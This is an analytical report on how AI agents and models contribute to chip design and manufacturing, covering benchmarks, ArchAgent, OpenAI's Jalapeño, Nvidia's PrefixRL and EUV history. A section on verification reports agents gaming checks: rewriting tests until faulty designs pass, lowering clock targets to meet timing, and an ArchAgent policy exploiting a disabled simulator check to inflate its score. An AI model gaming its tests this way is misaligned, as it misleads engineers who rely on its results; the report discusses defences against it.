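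The 70.7 percent is probably out of date, because OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It could also overstate the model's ability, because the fixes are public and models may have seen some of them in training. An attempt by GPT-5.4 cost $1.81 on average, or about $2.60 per repaired bug, which is trivial next to an engineer's salary. However, the benchmark includes tests that separate good repairs from bad ones, which Cui and colleagues could build because people had already fixed the bugs. A company with a new bug has to work out for itself which 30 percent of the repairs are wrong.

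### From specification to layout on a budget

A chip design is finished only when it works correctly, meets its timing and power targets, and fits in its area. Engineers call this closure. Closure is hard because a late signal in the finished layout may come from bad placement, a wrong constraint or the RTL itself, and an agent has to decide which to change.

CLOSER-Bench sets an agent three tasks on one design, an accelerator that filters a stream of data. In the first, the agent turns a specification into RTL. In the second, it receives correct but physically weak RTL and has to produce a layout. In the third, it goes from specification to layout. An agent that does well on the first two tasks but badly on the third can do the individual jobs but can't coordinate them. The smallest budget allows 40 simulations, 10 runs of synthesis or timing analysis, 3 attempts at placement and routing,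 and 4 hours.

A design that fails any correctness or manufacturing check scores zero. Otherwise, the score starts at 1, and each missed target multiplies it by:

(target / result)^weight

If area has a weight of 0.5 and the layout is 44 percent too large, the score drops to (1/1.44)^0.5, or 0.83. Zhou and colleagues also plan to record how early an agent makes progress, because two agents with the same final score may have used very different numbers of tool runs.

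The benchmark has no best score, because its developers hadn't yet run the three-way comparison when they described it in July 2026. They did report a pilot with ten smaller tasks. Two of these used the same circuit, which converts data from one width to another. In one, all three agents repaired two known faults in both of their attempts. In the other, they had to write a test program that would detect 17 hidden faults without raising an alarm on the correct circuit. GPT-5.6 in Codex caught all 17 in under 11 minutes. An agent using a model called Big-Pickle caught one, and DeepSeek-V4's program raised a false alarm. Each agent tried this second task only once, so the ranking could be partly luck, but agents that repair a circuit reliably evidently can't always test it.

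### ArchAgent and shrinking margins

The benchmarks mostly test whether agents can match what engineers have already done. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to beat the best human-designed cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from the slower main memory. When it is full, the replacement policy determines which data to discard. The simplest common policy, LRU, discards the data that the processor has gone longest without using. A better policy keeps data that the processor will need soon, so the processor waits less and completes more instructions per clock cycle.

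ArchAgent combines AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, with a processor simulator called ChampSim. The researchers give it an existing policy and a prompt describing the task. The models write variants of the policy, the simulator measures each one's instructions per cycle, and the system uses the better variants as starting points for the next round. ArchAgent can invent new mechanisms as well as adjust numbers.

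ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that beat the earlier best by 5.3 percent on recordings of programs from Google's data centres, run on four simulated cores. It took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent on SPEC 2006, a set of test programs long used by researchers. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) applied an extended version to prefetching, which is guessing what data the processor will need and fetching them early. The table gives replacement policies' speed gains over LRU and prefetchers' gains over the competition's standard design.

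| Task | Best human design | ArchAgent | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, Google programs, four cores | 2.9% | 8.2% | 2 days |
| Replacement, SPEC 2006, one core | 7.0% | 8.0% | 18 days |
| Prefetching, 2026 championship | about 3.5% | 3.8% | under 2 months |

The 5.3 percent is the difference between the two figures in the first row. Measured as a ratio of speeds, the gain is about 5.2 percent.

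Diminishing returns explain much of the contrast between the first two rows. Researchers had held cache replacement competitions since 2010, and each winner typically beat the last by 1 to 3 percent, with shrinking margins. Mockingjay, the best human-designed policy for SPEC, had beaten its predecessor by 1.2 percent. But it was 9.5 percent slower than plain LRU on Google's programs, so the field had evidently concentrated on SPEC and left easy gains on other programs.

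Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its SPEC gains three to five times as fast as people made earlier ones. That comparison relies on the earlier designers' own estimates of their development time and leaves out the computing ArchAgent needed. ArchAgent also started from Mockingjay's human-written code. If the estimate is roughly right, AI faces the same diminishing returns as people but gets through the research faster. The growth models make the same assumption when they treat AI as extra research effort.

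Slow simulation also held back the prefetching work. Testing one change could take 12 hours or more, and the system had to design prefetchers for three levels of cache. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore had it improve one level at a time, using shortened single-core simulations, and added multi-core tests only at the end. The final design gained little on multi-core processors. With one core and limited memory bandwidth, it gained 4.6 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the human winner. The small overall margin therefore doesn't prove that little room for improvement was left.

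The prefetching result is more trustworthy in one respect, because the final tests included programs that the system hadn't trained on. The two replacement policies were tested on longer runs of the same programs that ArchAgent had used to develop them, so some of the gain may not carry over to other programs.

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of AI chips grows 49 percent a year. At that rate, a 5.3 percent gain equals about seven weeks of progress, and a 0.9 percent gain about eight days. This comparison is rough because these policies are for general-purpose processors, not AI chips. A chip has many such mechanisms, and agents could work on all of them at once, but the gains wouldn't simply add up. For example, on SPEC, ArchAgent's policy beat LRU by 12.2 percent without prefetching but by only 8.0 percent with it, because good prefetching leaves fewer cache misses for the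 replacement policy to prevent.

People still chose the problem, wrote the prompts, supplied background literature, and checked that hardware could implement the winning policies. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware, "There is still a lot of human guidance".

### A processor from a 219-word document

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a test at the company Verkor in which an agent produced several versions of a complete processor in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document. The agent wrote the RTL and the tests, debugged both, and operated the layout software until every signal arrived in time for a 1.48 gigahertz clock. The researchers believe this was the first time an autonomous agent had taken a processor from specification to layout. They compare the processor's speed to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

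Humans contributed more to the design than 219 words. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the team's follow-up paper, acknowledges that the first version needed a very precise specification and had weaknesses in its understanding of timing and architecture. The agent could also compare its design with Spike, an existing simulator that defines how a RISC-V processor should behave. RISC-V is an open standard with many public designs, some of which the underlying language models may have seen in training. For a new kind of accelerator, there is no public design to draw on and often no trusted simulator for comparison.

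The layout measured 70 by 70 micrometres, or about 0.005 square millimetres, whereas an AI processor covers hundreds of square millimetres. The clock speed is a prediction by timing software, because the result was a layout file rather than a manufactured chip. In May 2026, version 2.0 took about 80 hours to design something less familiar, an accelerator for TurboQuant, which is a method of compressing data that language models keep in memory while they work.

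In *QiMeng*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) aim to automate both processor design and the accompanying software. They described their system as still in the first of three phases, with its components not yet joined together.

In a 2026 student competition, 108 teams used language models to write RTL for additions to a small processor. More than two thirds of the participants had never used Verilog, but they had mentors and could correct the code by hand. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 teams completed all four stages and that the two winning designs passed the final layout checks for an old 130 nm process. The dropout rate is weak evidence about language models because students leave voluntary competitions for many reasons, but writing the first RTL was clearly not enough to finish a chip.

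### How an agent can pass its own tests and still be wrong

An agent that misunderstands a request can write a circuit and a test that share the same mistake, a result Wang describes as "internally coherent and externally wrong". For example, an engineer might ask for a circuit that preserves throughput, and the agent might assume this means keeping up on average. Its circuit would then pass a test that measures the average rate. But if the neighbouring circuit sends data in bursts and has nowhere to store them, the finished chip would lose data. Any number of further tests written on the same assumption would also pass.

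For this reason, chip companies traditionally have different people write the design and the tests. Lee and colleagues, several of whom design chips at Meta, report many cases in which AI now generates both. Using a second AI model as the tester helps less than it seems, because the two models may share training data and misread the specification in the same way. An agent that can edit the tests may also rewrite a test until the faulty design passes, or meet a timing target by lowering the required clock speed.

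One of ArchAgent's early cache policies seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 percent. It did this by sending some data past the cache, which the simulator ChampSim doesn't support. ChampSim has a check against this, but compiling it to run fast removes the check. The data was lost, so the simulated memory had less work to do. In a real processor, the data would still have had to reach memory.

The second version had to stay within storage limits, and the language model itself wrote the function that reported how much storage each design used. Gonzalez and colleagues used other language models to check these reports and inspected the final design by hand.

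More simulation can't remove the problem, because engineers can test only a sample of the possible inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 10^22 years. A mathematical proof covers every input, but it shows only that the circuit has the property someone wrote down, which may not be the property the customer needed.

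A test can run every line of code without detecting a wrong answer, so code coverage doesn't show whether tests catch errors. Zhou and colleagues used a better check, inserting known faults to see whether the tests caught them. They also kept the final tests hidden and rebuilt each design with clean scripts, so an agent couldn't pass by tampering with the tests or the build scripts.

### When code is cheap

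If agents can write RTL in minutes, checking it may take up most of the development time. Suppose a company has enough servers and engineers to check 20 changes a day thoroughly. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day, the company can still accept at most 20. The agent helps only if it proposes better changes or makes checking faster.

A small change to a chip design can require a lot of checking. Wang notes that editing one line can affect the timing of a large part of a chip if many circuits use the affected signal, and that a long rewrite may leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged. He proposes recording which test results depend on which parts of the design, so that engineers repeat only the tests a change could affect. Some changes would still require repeating nearly all the tests.

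AI can also speed up verification. GPT-5.6 found all 17 hidden faults in the pilot, and HORIZON's tasks included writing test inputs, checkers and assertions. Participants at the workshop summarised by Chen and colleagues discussed using language models to generate unusual test programs, and other AI methods to speed up the solvers used for mathematical proofs. Cheaper computing would also make more verification affordable. More servers can test more designs at once, but they don't shorten a single run of a simulator like ChampSim, which can't divide its work between processor cores. Some of ChampSim's multi-core tests take two to four days. Gupta and colleagues suggest using simulators that run on specialised hardware instead.

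Better verification could save more time than faster coding, because an agent that caught a serious fault before tape-out could prevent a second fabrication run. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon and 75 percent were behind schedule. A vendor sponsored the survey, and companies may define success differently.

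## AI in the design of chips that companies have built

Several companies have used AI to design parts of chips that they then manufactured. The best-documented example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI designed it for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and worked with Broadcom, an American firm that helps other companies turn designs into working chips. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June 2026, it said that going from initial design to tape-out had taken nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced custom chip.

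### When the nine months began

"Initial design" meant the first RTL code, which is where OpenAI's engineers started counting in their talk at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on new processors, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). They had worked out the architecture's concept in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. On a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI and Broadcom had been designing the chip for about 18 months, which puts the start in spring 2024.

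| Starting point | Date | Months to tape-out in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom begins | about April 2024 | 19 |
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | mid-2024 | 16 |
| Concept for the architecture | late 2024 | about 12 |
| First RTL code | February 2025 | 9 |

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the old norm was 18 months to two years. Nine months would be 50 to 63 percent less. But Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a consultancy's analysis written partly with AI, gives 18 to 24 months as a fast time for the whole path from concept to tape-out. Jalapeño was only 11 to 33 percent faster than that if counted from the first hiring, and it was within the normal range if counted from Altman's starting date. These longer counts are somewhat unfair to OpenAI because it had to build a chip team from nothing.

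OpenAI credited the speed not only to AI but also to close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers and to Broadcom's expertise. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggested another reason, that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. However, Ho later said that most of the RTL on the main die was new, apart from some interface circuits. Broadcom's experience could still have saved time elsewhere, for example in packaging, which the company had spent years developing for Google's TPUs.

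Futurum proposes watching whether OpenAI's second chip, already in development, arrives faster than the first. A faster second chip would be only weak evidence that AI speeds up chip design, because the team now has working code, tools and experience, and would probably be faster anyway.

### What people did and what the models did

On average, fewer than 100 people at OpenAI worked on its Jalapeño chip, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). They designed the accelerator, its memory system and the network between chips, while Broadcom worked mainly on physical design and manufacture. OpenAI hasn't claimed that AI invented the architecture.

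The engineers wrote more than half of the chip's core in XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google. Designers describe a circuit in something close to ordinary programming code, and XLS translates it into Verilog. This suits language models, which were trained on far more ordinary code than Verilog. The engineers used models to analyse, change or write parts of the design, then checked the results.

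Much of the AI's work was repetitive. At an event held by the EDA company Synopsys, Ho described starting hundreds of agents that worked overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, figured out what had gone wrong, changed the design tools' settings and tried again. The team also used existing EDA software.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the company's podcast a few weeks before tape-out that the models had greatly reduced the area of components that people had already optimised. He didn't think they had found anything that human designers couldn't have. He said experts who reviewed a change often found that it had been on their own list, among some 20 things that would have taken them another month. As with ArchAgent, this looks like extra research effort, since the models evidently did more of the work engineers already knew how to do.

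AI may have improved the chip more than it shortened the schedule. As the deadline approached, the team chose to keep the optimisations running instead of stopping to study them, and engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL.

The models improved during the project. OpenAI began with o3, which it released in early 2025. By the end, engineers were using forerunners of GPT-6 Astra that could work directly in Verilog and, according to Infobae, were close to operating some design tools on their own. Current models can therefore probably do more than the gains in Jalapeño suggest. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it was making significant gains with the same approach on AMD's hardware. AMD's circuits are a harder test because engineers with decades of experience designed them.

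### What the percentages measure

At Hot Chips, OpenAI compared several AI-optimised parts of Jalapeño with human baselines. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists five results.

| Part | What it does | Gain | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies two 16-bit numbers | 56% | Power, performance or area, not specified |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products | 21% | Power, performance or area, not specified |
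| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% | Power, performance or area, not specified |
| Matrix unit | Multiplies grids of numbers | 10% | Area |
| SIMD unit | Applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% | Area |

The 56 percent could mean very different things. If it is a reduction in area, the new multiplier takes up 44 percent of the old one's space, so more than twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. If it is a reduction in a combined score that multiplies power, delay and area, cutting each by 24 percent would achieve it, because 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.44.

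The area figures are clearer, but they also depend on test conditions. A designer can usually make a circuit smaller by letting it run more slowly. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI said the new blocks also had better timing and power, but didn't give the exact voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions for the comparison.

The baseline also matters, because a 10 percent saving is much more impressive against a circuit that engineers have refined for months than against a first draft. Brockman spoke of components that people had already optimised, while Shan and colleagues write of improvements over the initial blocks.

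Gains shrink at each step from a single circuit to the whole chip. A matrix unit contains registers and wiring as well as multipliers and adders, so a much better multiplier makes the unit only somewhat smaller. The unit also shares the die with memory, networks and other logic. If, for illustration, matrix units fill 30 percent of the die, making them 10 percent smaller saves 3 percent of the die. If SIMD units fill another 10 percent, their 8 percent reduction saves a further 0.8 percent of the die.

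Designers can gain more by filling that space with extra matrix units. In this example the original units would need only 27 percent of the die, so the full 30 percent would hold 11 percent more of them. Peak arithmetic speed would rise by 11 percent if the chip could supply enough power. At the recent growth rate of performance per dollar, an 11 percent gain equals about three months of progress, and a 3 percent gain about four weeks. But inference speed is often limited by how fast data arrives from memory, which extra matrix units don't improve.

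A small saving can also be valuable when space is tight. The optimised circuits let the team fit some logic into a part of the chip where it would otherwise have been too big. Without them, engineers might have had to rearrange the neighbouring blocks or leave something out, which is expensive close to tape-out.

### Circuits in Nvidia's and Google's chips

Nvidia put AI-designed circuits into its products several years earlier. It described a system called PrefixRL that designs parallel prefix circuits, which chips use for addition, among other things. When a computer adds two binary numbers, each digit may pass a carry to the next, just as in addition on paper. Waiting for a carry to travel through 64 digits would be slow, so a prefix circuit works out the carries for groups of digits at the same time and then combines the groups. Designers can arrange the groups in a great many ways, and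 the faster arrangements generally need more logic gates.

PrefixRL learned to arrange them by reinforcement learning, the same general method as AlphaChip. It added or removed points where groups combine, and received a reward when the circuit became smaller or faster. One 64-bit adder it designed was 25 percent smaller than a comparable design from a leading EDA tool, according to a copy of Nvidia's post on ALLPCB. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI.

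These circuits are tiny. The adder in Nvidia's example measures 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 copies were that size, they would cover about 0.4 square millimetres of the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. Making each one 25 percent smaller would have saved less than 0.02 percent of the die. Faster adders could matter more if they sat on the paths that limit the clock speed, but we can't tell from the number of copies whether they did.

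According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Nvidia has since trained language models on its own RTL, documentation and engineering records, which EDA vendors cannot access. The shortage of public RTL is therefore less of an obstacle for a company with decades of private designs than for a newcomer. Nvidia distinguishes this kind of automation from autonomous chip design.

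Google uses AlphaChip to lay out its TPUs, and it has also used AI to improve their circuits. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, the system that later powered ArchAgent, had rewritten part of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit to remove unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, Google DeepMind acknowledged that the synthesis software had independently found the same improvement at a later stage of the design process. The experiment showed that a language model could safely improve an already well-optimised circuit, but the change may not have improved the finished chip.

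The EDA vendors' figures cover many more chips but give less detail about each. In 2023 and 2024, Synopsys and Cadence each announced that customers had completed hundreds of designs with their AI tools. The first generation of these tools mostly searched for better settings for tasks such as placement and routing, after engineers had set the goals and limits. The announcements are good evidence that chip companies find the tools useful. But the totals include a design whether AI improved the whole layout or only one block, and vendors have an incentive to publicise the tasks on which their software did best.

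If AI has already helped design hundreds of chips, the recent growth in FLOP per dollar includes some of AI's contribution. A forecaster who added the full benefit of AI design tools to the current trend would count part of that benefit twice.

### No comparable chip without AI

Nobody has built the same chip twice, once with AI and once without. The closest comparisons are between Jalapeño and Nvidia's chips, which differ in many other ways.

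OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput on three openly available models. OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Per package, Jalapeño did about 11 percent more work than the GB200 on one model, but 17 and 23 percent less than the GB300 on the other two. Jalapeño did this with one large compute die, while a Blackwell package has two.

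Jalapeño is also made on a newer process, TSMC's N3P, while Blackwell uses one from the 5 nm family. TSMC says that N3E, the predecessor of N3P, uses less power than N5, and the saving it gives is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much work per watt. This applies only to logic, not memory, but the newer process could still explain a good part of Jalapeño's advantage.

Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison. Rubin uses the same process and memory generation as Jalapeño, and it taped out only a month earlier. They found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than the best published Rubin results, and almost the same output per dollar of total cost. Jalapeño's cost advantage comes partly from Broadcom's profit margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's.

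Jalapeño may have considerable room to improve on those results. Rubin's figures include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño ran without it, and Shan and colleagues say the technique typically makes output three to five times cheaper. However, OpenAI supplied the numbers. The analysts watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory but didn't run the full set of tests. The runs used single requests with fairly long prompts, which are easier to optimise for than the long sessions of AI agents.

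Even if OpenAI's chip clearly beat Nvidia's Rubin, that wouldn't show how much AI had helped, because Nvidia also uses AI in its design work, and OpenAI knew its workload unusually well, hired very good engineers and spent a lot of money.

A company could learn more by running an experiment inside an ordinary project. It could divide a chip's blocks at random into two groups, give engineers AI for one group and only conventional tools for the other, and set the same deadline for both. It would then compare speed, power, area and working hours under identical conditions. Blocks vary greatly in difficulty, so the experiment would need dozens of them. The experiment would measure AI's effect on individual blocks well, but not whether AI had led the architects to a better overall design.

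### Redwood and the one-week chip

Two young companies want AI to do far more of the work than it did for Jalapeño. In late August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator that it said AI had designed almost entirely. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company said its AI then took less than two weeks to write and verify the RTL and produce the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.

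Redwood had not reached tape-out when Tom's Hardware reported on it in September. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits a user can configure after manufacture, and in that form it can run models with more than a billion parameters. This is a serious test of whether the logic works, because an FPGA runs far more clock cycles than a software simulation in the same time. It doesn't test whether the design would reach its intended speed and power as a chip of its own, or whether a fab could make it with an acceptable yield.

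Architect Labs also claims that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. That figure compares a product on sale with a projection of how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it in an 8 nm process. The Orin Nano also has to do many jobs besides running AI models, so a dedicated accelerator ought to be more efficient, whether people or AI designed it.

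Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's lead researchers, hopes to shorten the design of a chip to about a week, but it has no chip yet that would show how close it is to that goal. OpenAI took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from first RTL to tape-out, then waited six more months, until May 2026, for the first chips. Cutting the nine months to one week would have shortened the whole process from 15 months to a little over six, making it about 2.4 times as fast.

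### A chip for every AI architecture

The best argument for large gains is that if designing a chip became quick and cheap, companies could build a new one for each important type of AI model. The whole chip would then suit its task better, so the argument doesn't depend on making multipliers smaller.

Different tasks and types of model need different chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, explained on OpenAI's podcast that a chip for training needs more arithmetic and networking, while one for inference needs more memory, and faster access to it, relative to its arithmetic. A model that uses 4-bit numbers wastes circuits built for 16 bits, and a model that rarely needs distant data wastes a fast network between distant parts of the chip. The roughly 200-fold gain from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 came largely from architectural changes and new number formats of this kind.

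High design costs now rule out most such chips. As an invented example, suppose a specialised chip cuts what a company spends on running a certain type of model by 20 percent, and that it costs $450 million in engineering and $50 million in masks and test runs. The company would have to spend $2.5 billion running that type of model to save $500 million and break even. If AI made the engineering ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall to $95 million, and spending of $475 million would be enough. Many more tasks would then justify their own chip, although the cost of masks and test runs would set a lower limit on the spending needed.

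Design speed matters as much as cost, because architects who need two years to develop a chip have to guess what models will look like when it arrives. To be safe, they make the chip flexible. Brockman said OpenAI had told chip start-ups years ago what kinds of models were coming, and many didn't listen. If design took much less time, architects could wait until a new type of model had been shown to work before designing a chip for it. They could also design several chips on paper, test the model on a simulation of each, and change the model and the chip together.

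Software used to be a strong objection to this plan. A new chip needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices, and experts can take a long time to make them fast. Code for Nvidia's GPUs generally keeps working on the next generation, which makes customers reluctant to switch. Jalapeño is good evidence that AI can weaken this objection. On one test of attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other, the chip initially reached 0.31 percent of its theoretical limit. OpenAI's models rewrote the code and reached 88.94 percent in about 40 hours. On selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. The team also took on three models that weren't in its original plan and had them running at high performance within two months.

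If all this works, AI would improve the hardware that runs AI by much more than the few percent available from better circuits. Companies could build a chip suited to a new type of model while that model was still in use, and the savings would pay for using more AI to design the next chip.

Jalapeño's architecture is a reason to doubt that companies would want very specialised chips, even if they were cheap to design. OpenAI considered separate chips for different phases of inference, such as reading the prompt and generating the answer, but chose one balanced chip. The balance of work between phases keeps changing, which would leave specialised chips idle while still drawing power. Shan and colleagues also describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip that runs other companies' models well.

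This problem can quickly cancel the gains. Suppose a data centre devotes half its chips to reading prompts and half to generating answers, and each chip is 1.5 times as productive at its own task as a general chip. If both tasks need the same amount of work, the data centre does 1.5 times as much as one with general chips. If reading prompts grows to three quarters of the work, the chips for that task limit the data centre to the output of one with general chips, and two thirds of its capacity for generating answers is idle.

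Faster design would make such mistakes less likely, because architects could predict next year's mix of work more easily than the mix three years ahead. But owners normally keep their chips for several years, and the work can change many times in that time. Very narrow chips would make most sense for large, stable tasks, or for owners who could afford to replace them often.

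## Time and capital in chip manufacturing

A company that could design a chip in a week would still have to wait months for a fab to make it. If the chip needed a new kind of machine, the wait could last many years. Sceptics see these delays, and the enormous cost of fabs, as major reasons AI will do little to speed up chip progress. The history of EUV lithography is a good test of their argument, because EUV was the industry's biggest equipment change in decades and its developers left good records.

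### EUV lithography from 1985 to 2019

In 1985, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT printed a first pattern by reflecting EUV light, then called soft X-rays, off curved mirrors. Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, recalls that the audience at a conference the next year took it for "a big fish story". According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reviewers also dismissed a 1986 proposal to the US government from researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, saying that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres.

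*EUV Lithography* gives the resolution of Kinoshita's first images as 4 micrometres, and AT&T had printed 50 nm features by 1990. The next 29 years went mostly into the harder work of making EUV lithography fast, reliable and cheap enough for a factory.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The best mirrors, made of many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflect only about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent is left (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028).

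The mirrors also need an almost perfect shape. Around 1990 the best manufacturers could shape such a surface to within about 8 nm, but a practical machine needed 0.5 nm or better. Kinoshita's supplier, Tinsley, thought it could make any mirror it could measure, but an interferometer, which measures a surface by comparing two beams of light, is only as accurate as its own optics. Gary Sommargren of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory avoided this limit by using the nearly perfect spherical wave that leaves the end of a thin glass fibre as the reference. Better measurement and repeated polishing reduced the error to 0.3 nm by 2000.

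The light source took longer to develop. In 2005, Kinoshita put the best sources at about 10 watts, while a machine needed 115 watts to expose 100 wafers an hour. At 10 watts, it would have exposed about nine an hour. A more sensitive resist could have reduced the power needed to about 30 watts, but sensitive resists tended to print rougher edges. According to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*, the first prototype, in 2006, needed more than 21 hours for a single wafer.

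Cymer, a company in San Diego, developed the winning design. Its laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, striking each one twice to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that Cymer had an unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and in 2014 first showed how to reach 250 watts. That was enough for 125 wafers an hour.

Chipmakers then had to learn to use the machines. ASML shipped a pre-production system to Samsung in 2010, but the first products with EUV-made chips, two Samsung phones, came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, says in *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an article on ASML's own website, that customers needed one or two process nodes to mature the technology. They had to adapt masks, resists and design software, and each change affected the others. Benschop admits that his earlier prediction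 of volume production in 2006 was off by 13 years.

VerWey lists some of the money. Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992, and in 1997 a group of companies led by Intel committed $250 million to US government laboratories. DARPA, the US military's research agency, estimated that it had spent $1 billion on advanced lithography by 2005. In 2012, when ASML was short of cash, Intel promised it $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC promised $1 billion each, all in exchange for shares. ASML also offered $2.5 billion for Cymer. These sums total about $10 billion. Some of that money paid for things other than EUV research, but the list also leaves out most of what ASML and its suppliers spent themselves.

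### Which delays more thinking could have shortened

The causes of delay overlapped, so the next table sorts them only roughly. Its last column is a judgement about what far more intelligence, without extra laboratories, might have changed.

| Delay | Main cause | Would more thinking have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the late 1980s | Reviewers misjudged physics and future demand | Yes |
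| Work on rival methods, until about 2005 | Uncertainty that only experiments could fully resolve | Partly |
| Accurate mirrors, about 1990–2000 | Measurement methods, repeated polishing | Partly |
| End of US government programme, mid-1990s | Funding | No |
| Weak demand in the early 2000s | Older lithography kept improving | No |
| Powerful light source, about 2005–2014 | Experiments on full-size equipment | Somewhat |
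| Use in fabs, 2010–2019 | Low productivity, trial production, masks and resists | Somewhat |

Better judgement could have saved the most time when companies were choosing between lithography methods. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays shone directly through a mask, electron beams and ion beams. IBM and NTT gave up the X-ray method because they couldn't solve the problems with its masks. Nikon kept working on electron beams until 2005, when it accepted that the beams would never expose wafers quickly enough. An AI with an excellent grasp of physics might have predicted some of these failures years earlier.

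Sommargren's measuring method is the best example of an idea that removed an obstacle, but people still had to polish and measure the mirrors repeatedly. The light source seems to have depended even more on trials. Groups in Japan, Europe and the United States worked on it at the same time, and early successes led Cymer's engineers to underestimate the difficulty.

Some of the delay also occurred because chipmakers needed EUV less urgently, not because of research. Engineers could make smaller features with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the longer-wavelength light that fabs already used, by exposing a layer several times. This was slow and expensive, but it worked. By ASML's estimate, a 7 nm chip takes 9 steps with EUV and 34 with DUV.

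With abundant thinking and money, EUV might have taken roughly 15 to 19 years instead of 34. This rough estimate assumes that the 12 years from Kinoshita's first pattern to the start of ASML's programme, a period of small budgets and widespread doubt, could have been cut to four. If better ideas had then cut the remaining 22 years by a third, the total would have been about 19 years. Cutting them by half would have made it 15. Both reductions are guesses, and optimists could reasonably argue for larger ones if AI had also directed many more experiments in parallel.

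### Why one trial takes months

Even when all of a fab's machines work, engineers learn slowly because wafers take a long time to process. Zihao Wang, whose paper on chip verification appeared earlier, cites a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association account that wafer fabrication takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. These times may have changed somewhat since then.

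A wafer goes through hundreds of steps. If it took 17 weeks to complete 700 of them, each would take about four hours on average, although many steps need far less machine time than that. Much of the rest is waiting. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one machine and wafers that arrive at random:

average time at the machine = processing time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time a machine is busy. In a simple model of one machine with random arrivals, a wafer spends twice its processing time at the machine at 50 percent utilisation, and ten times its processing time at 90 percent. Real queues are shorter because a fab has many parallel machines and plans its arrivals, but wafers still wait longer when machines are busier. Owners want high utilisation because the machines can cost hundreds of millions. Money can shorten the wait, since a fab can buy spare machines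 or send urgent test wafers to the front of the queue, but it can't shorten the processing itself.

Engineers can check some steps before a wafer is finished, by measuring a film right after depositing it or running a short sequence of steps on its own. But some faults appear only when the transistors and wires are complete and engineers can test the circuit. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each of 700 steps worked 99.9 percent of the time, only about half the chips would get through all of them without a fault (0.999^700 ≈ 0.50).

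A wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, so engineers can complete about three or four full cycles a year in which each trial builds on the last. They can start new test wafers every week, but they must choose the settings before they know how the earlier ones turned out. If AI halved the number of successive full cycles, as better choices halved the cost in Lam's etching game, it would save far more time than analyzing each result faster would.

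### Three delays

How long an improvement takes to reach customers depends on what has to change.

| Change | What has to happen | Approximate delay |
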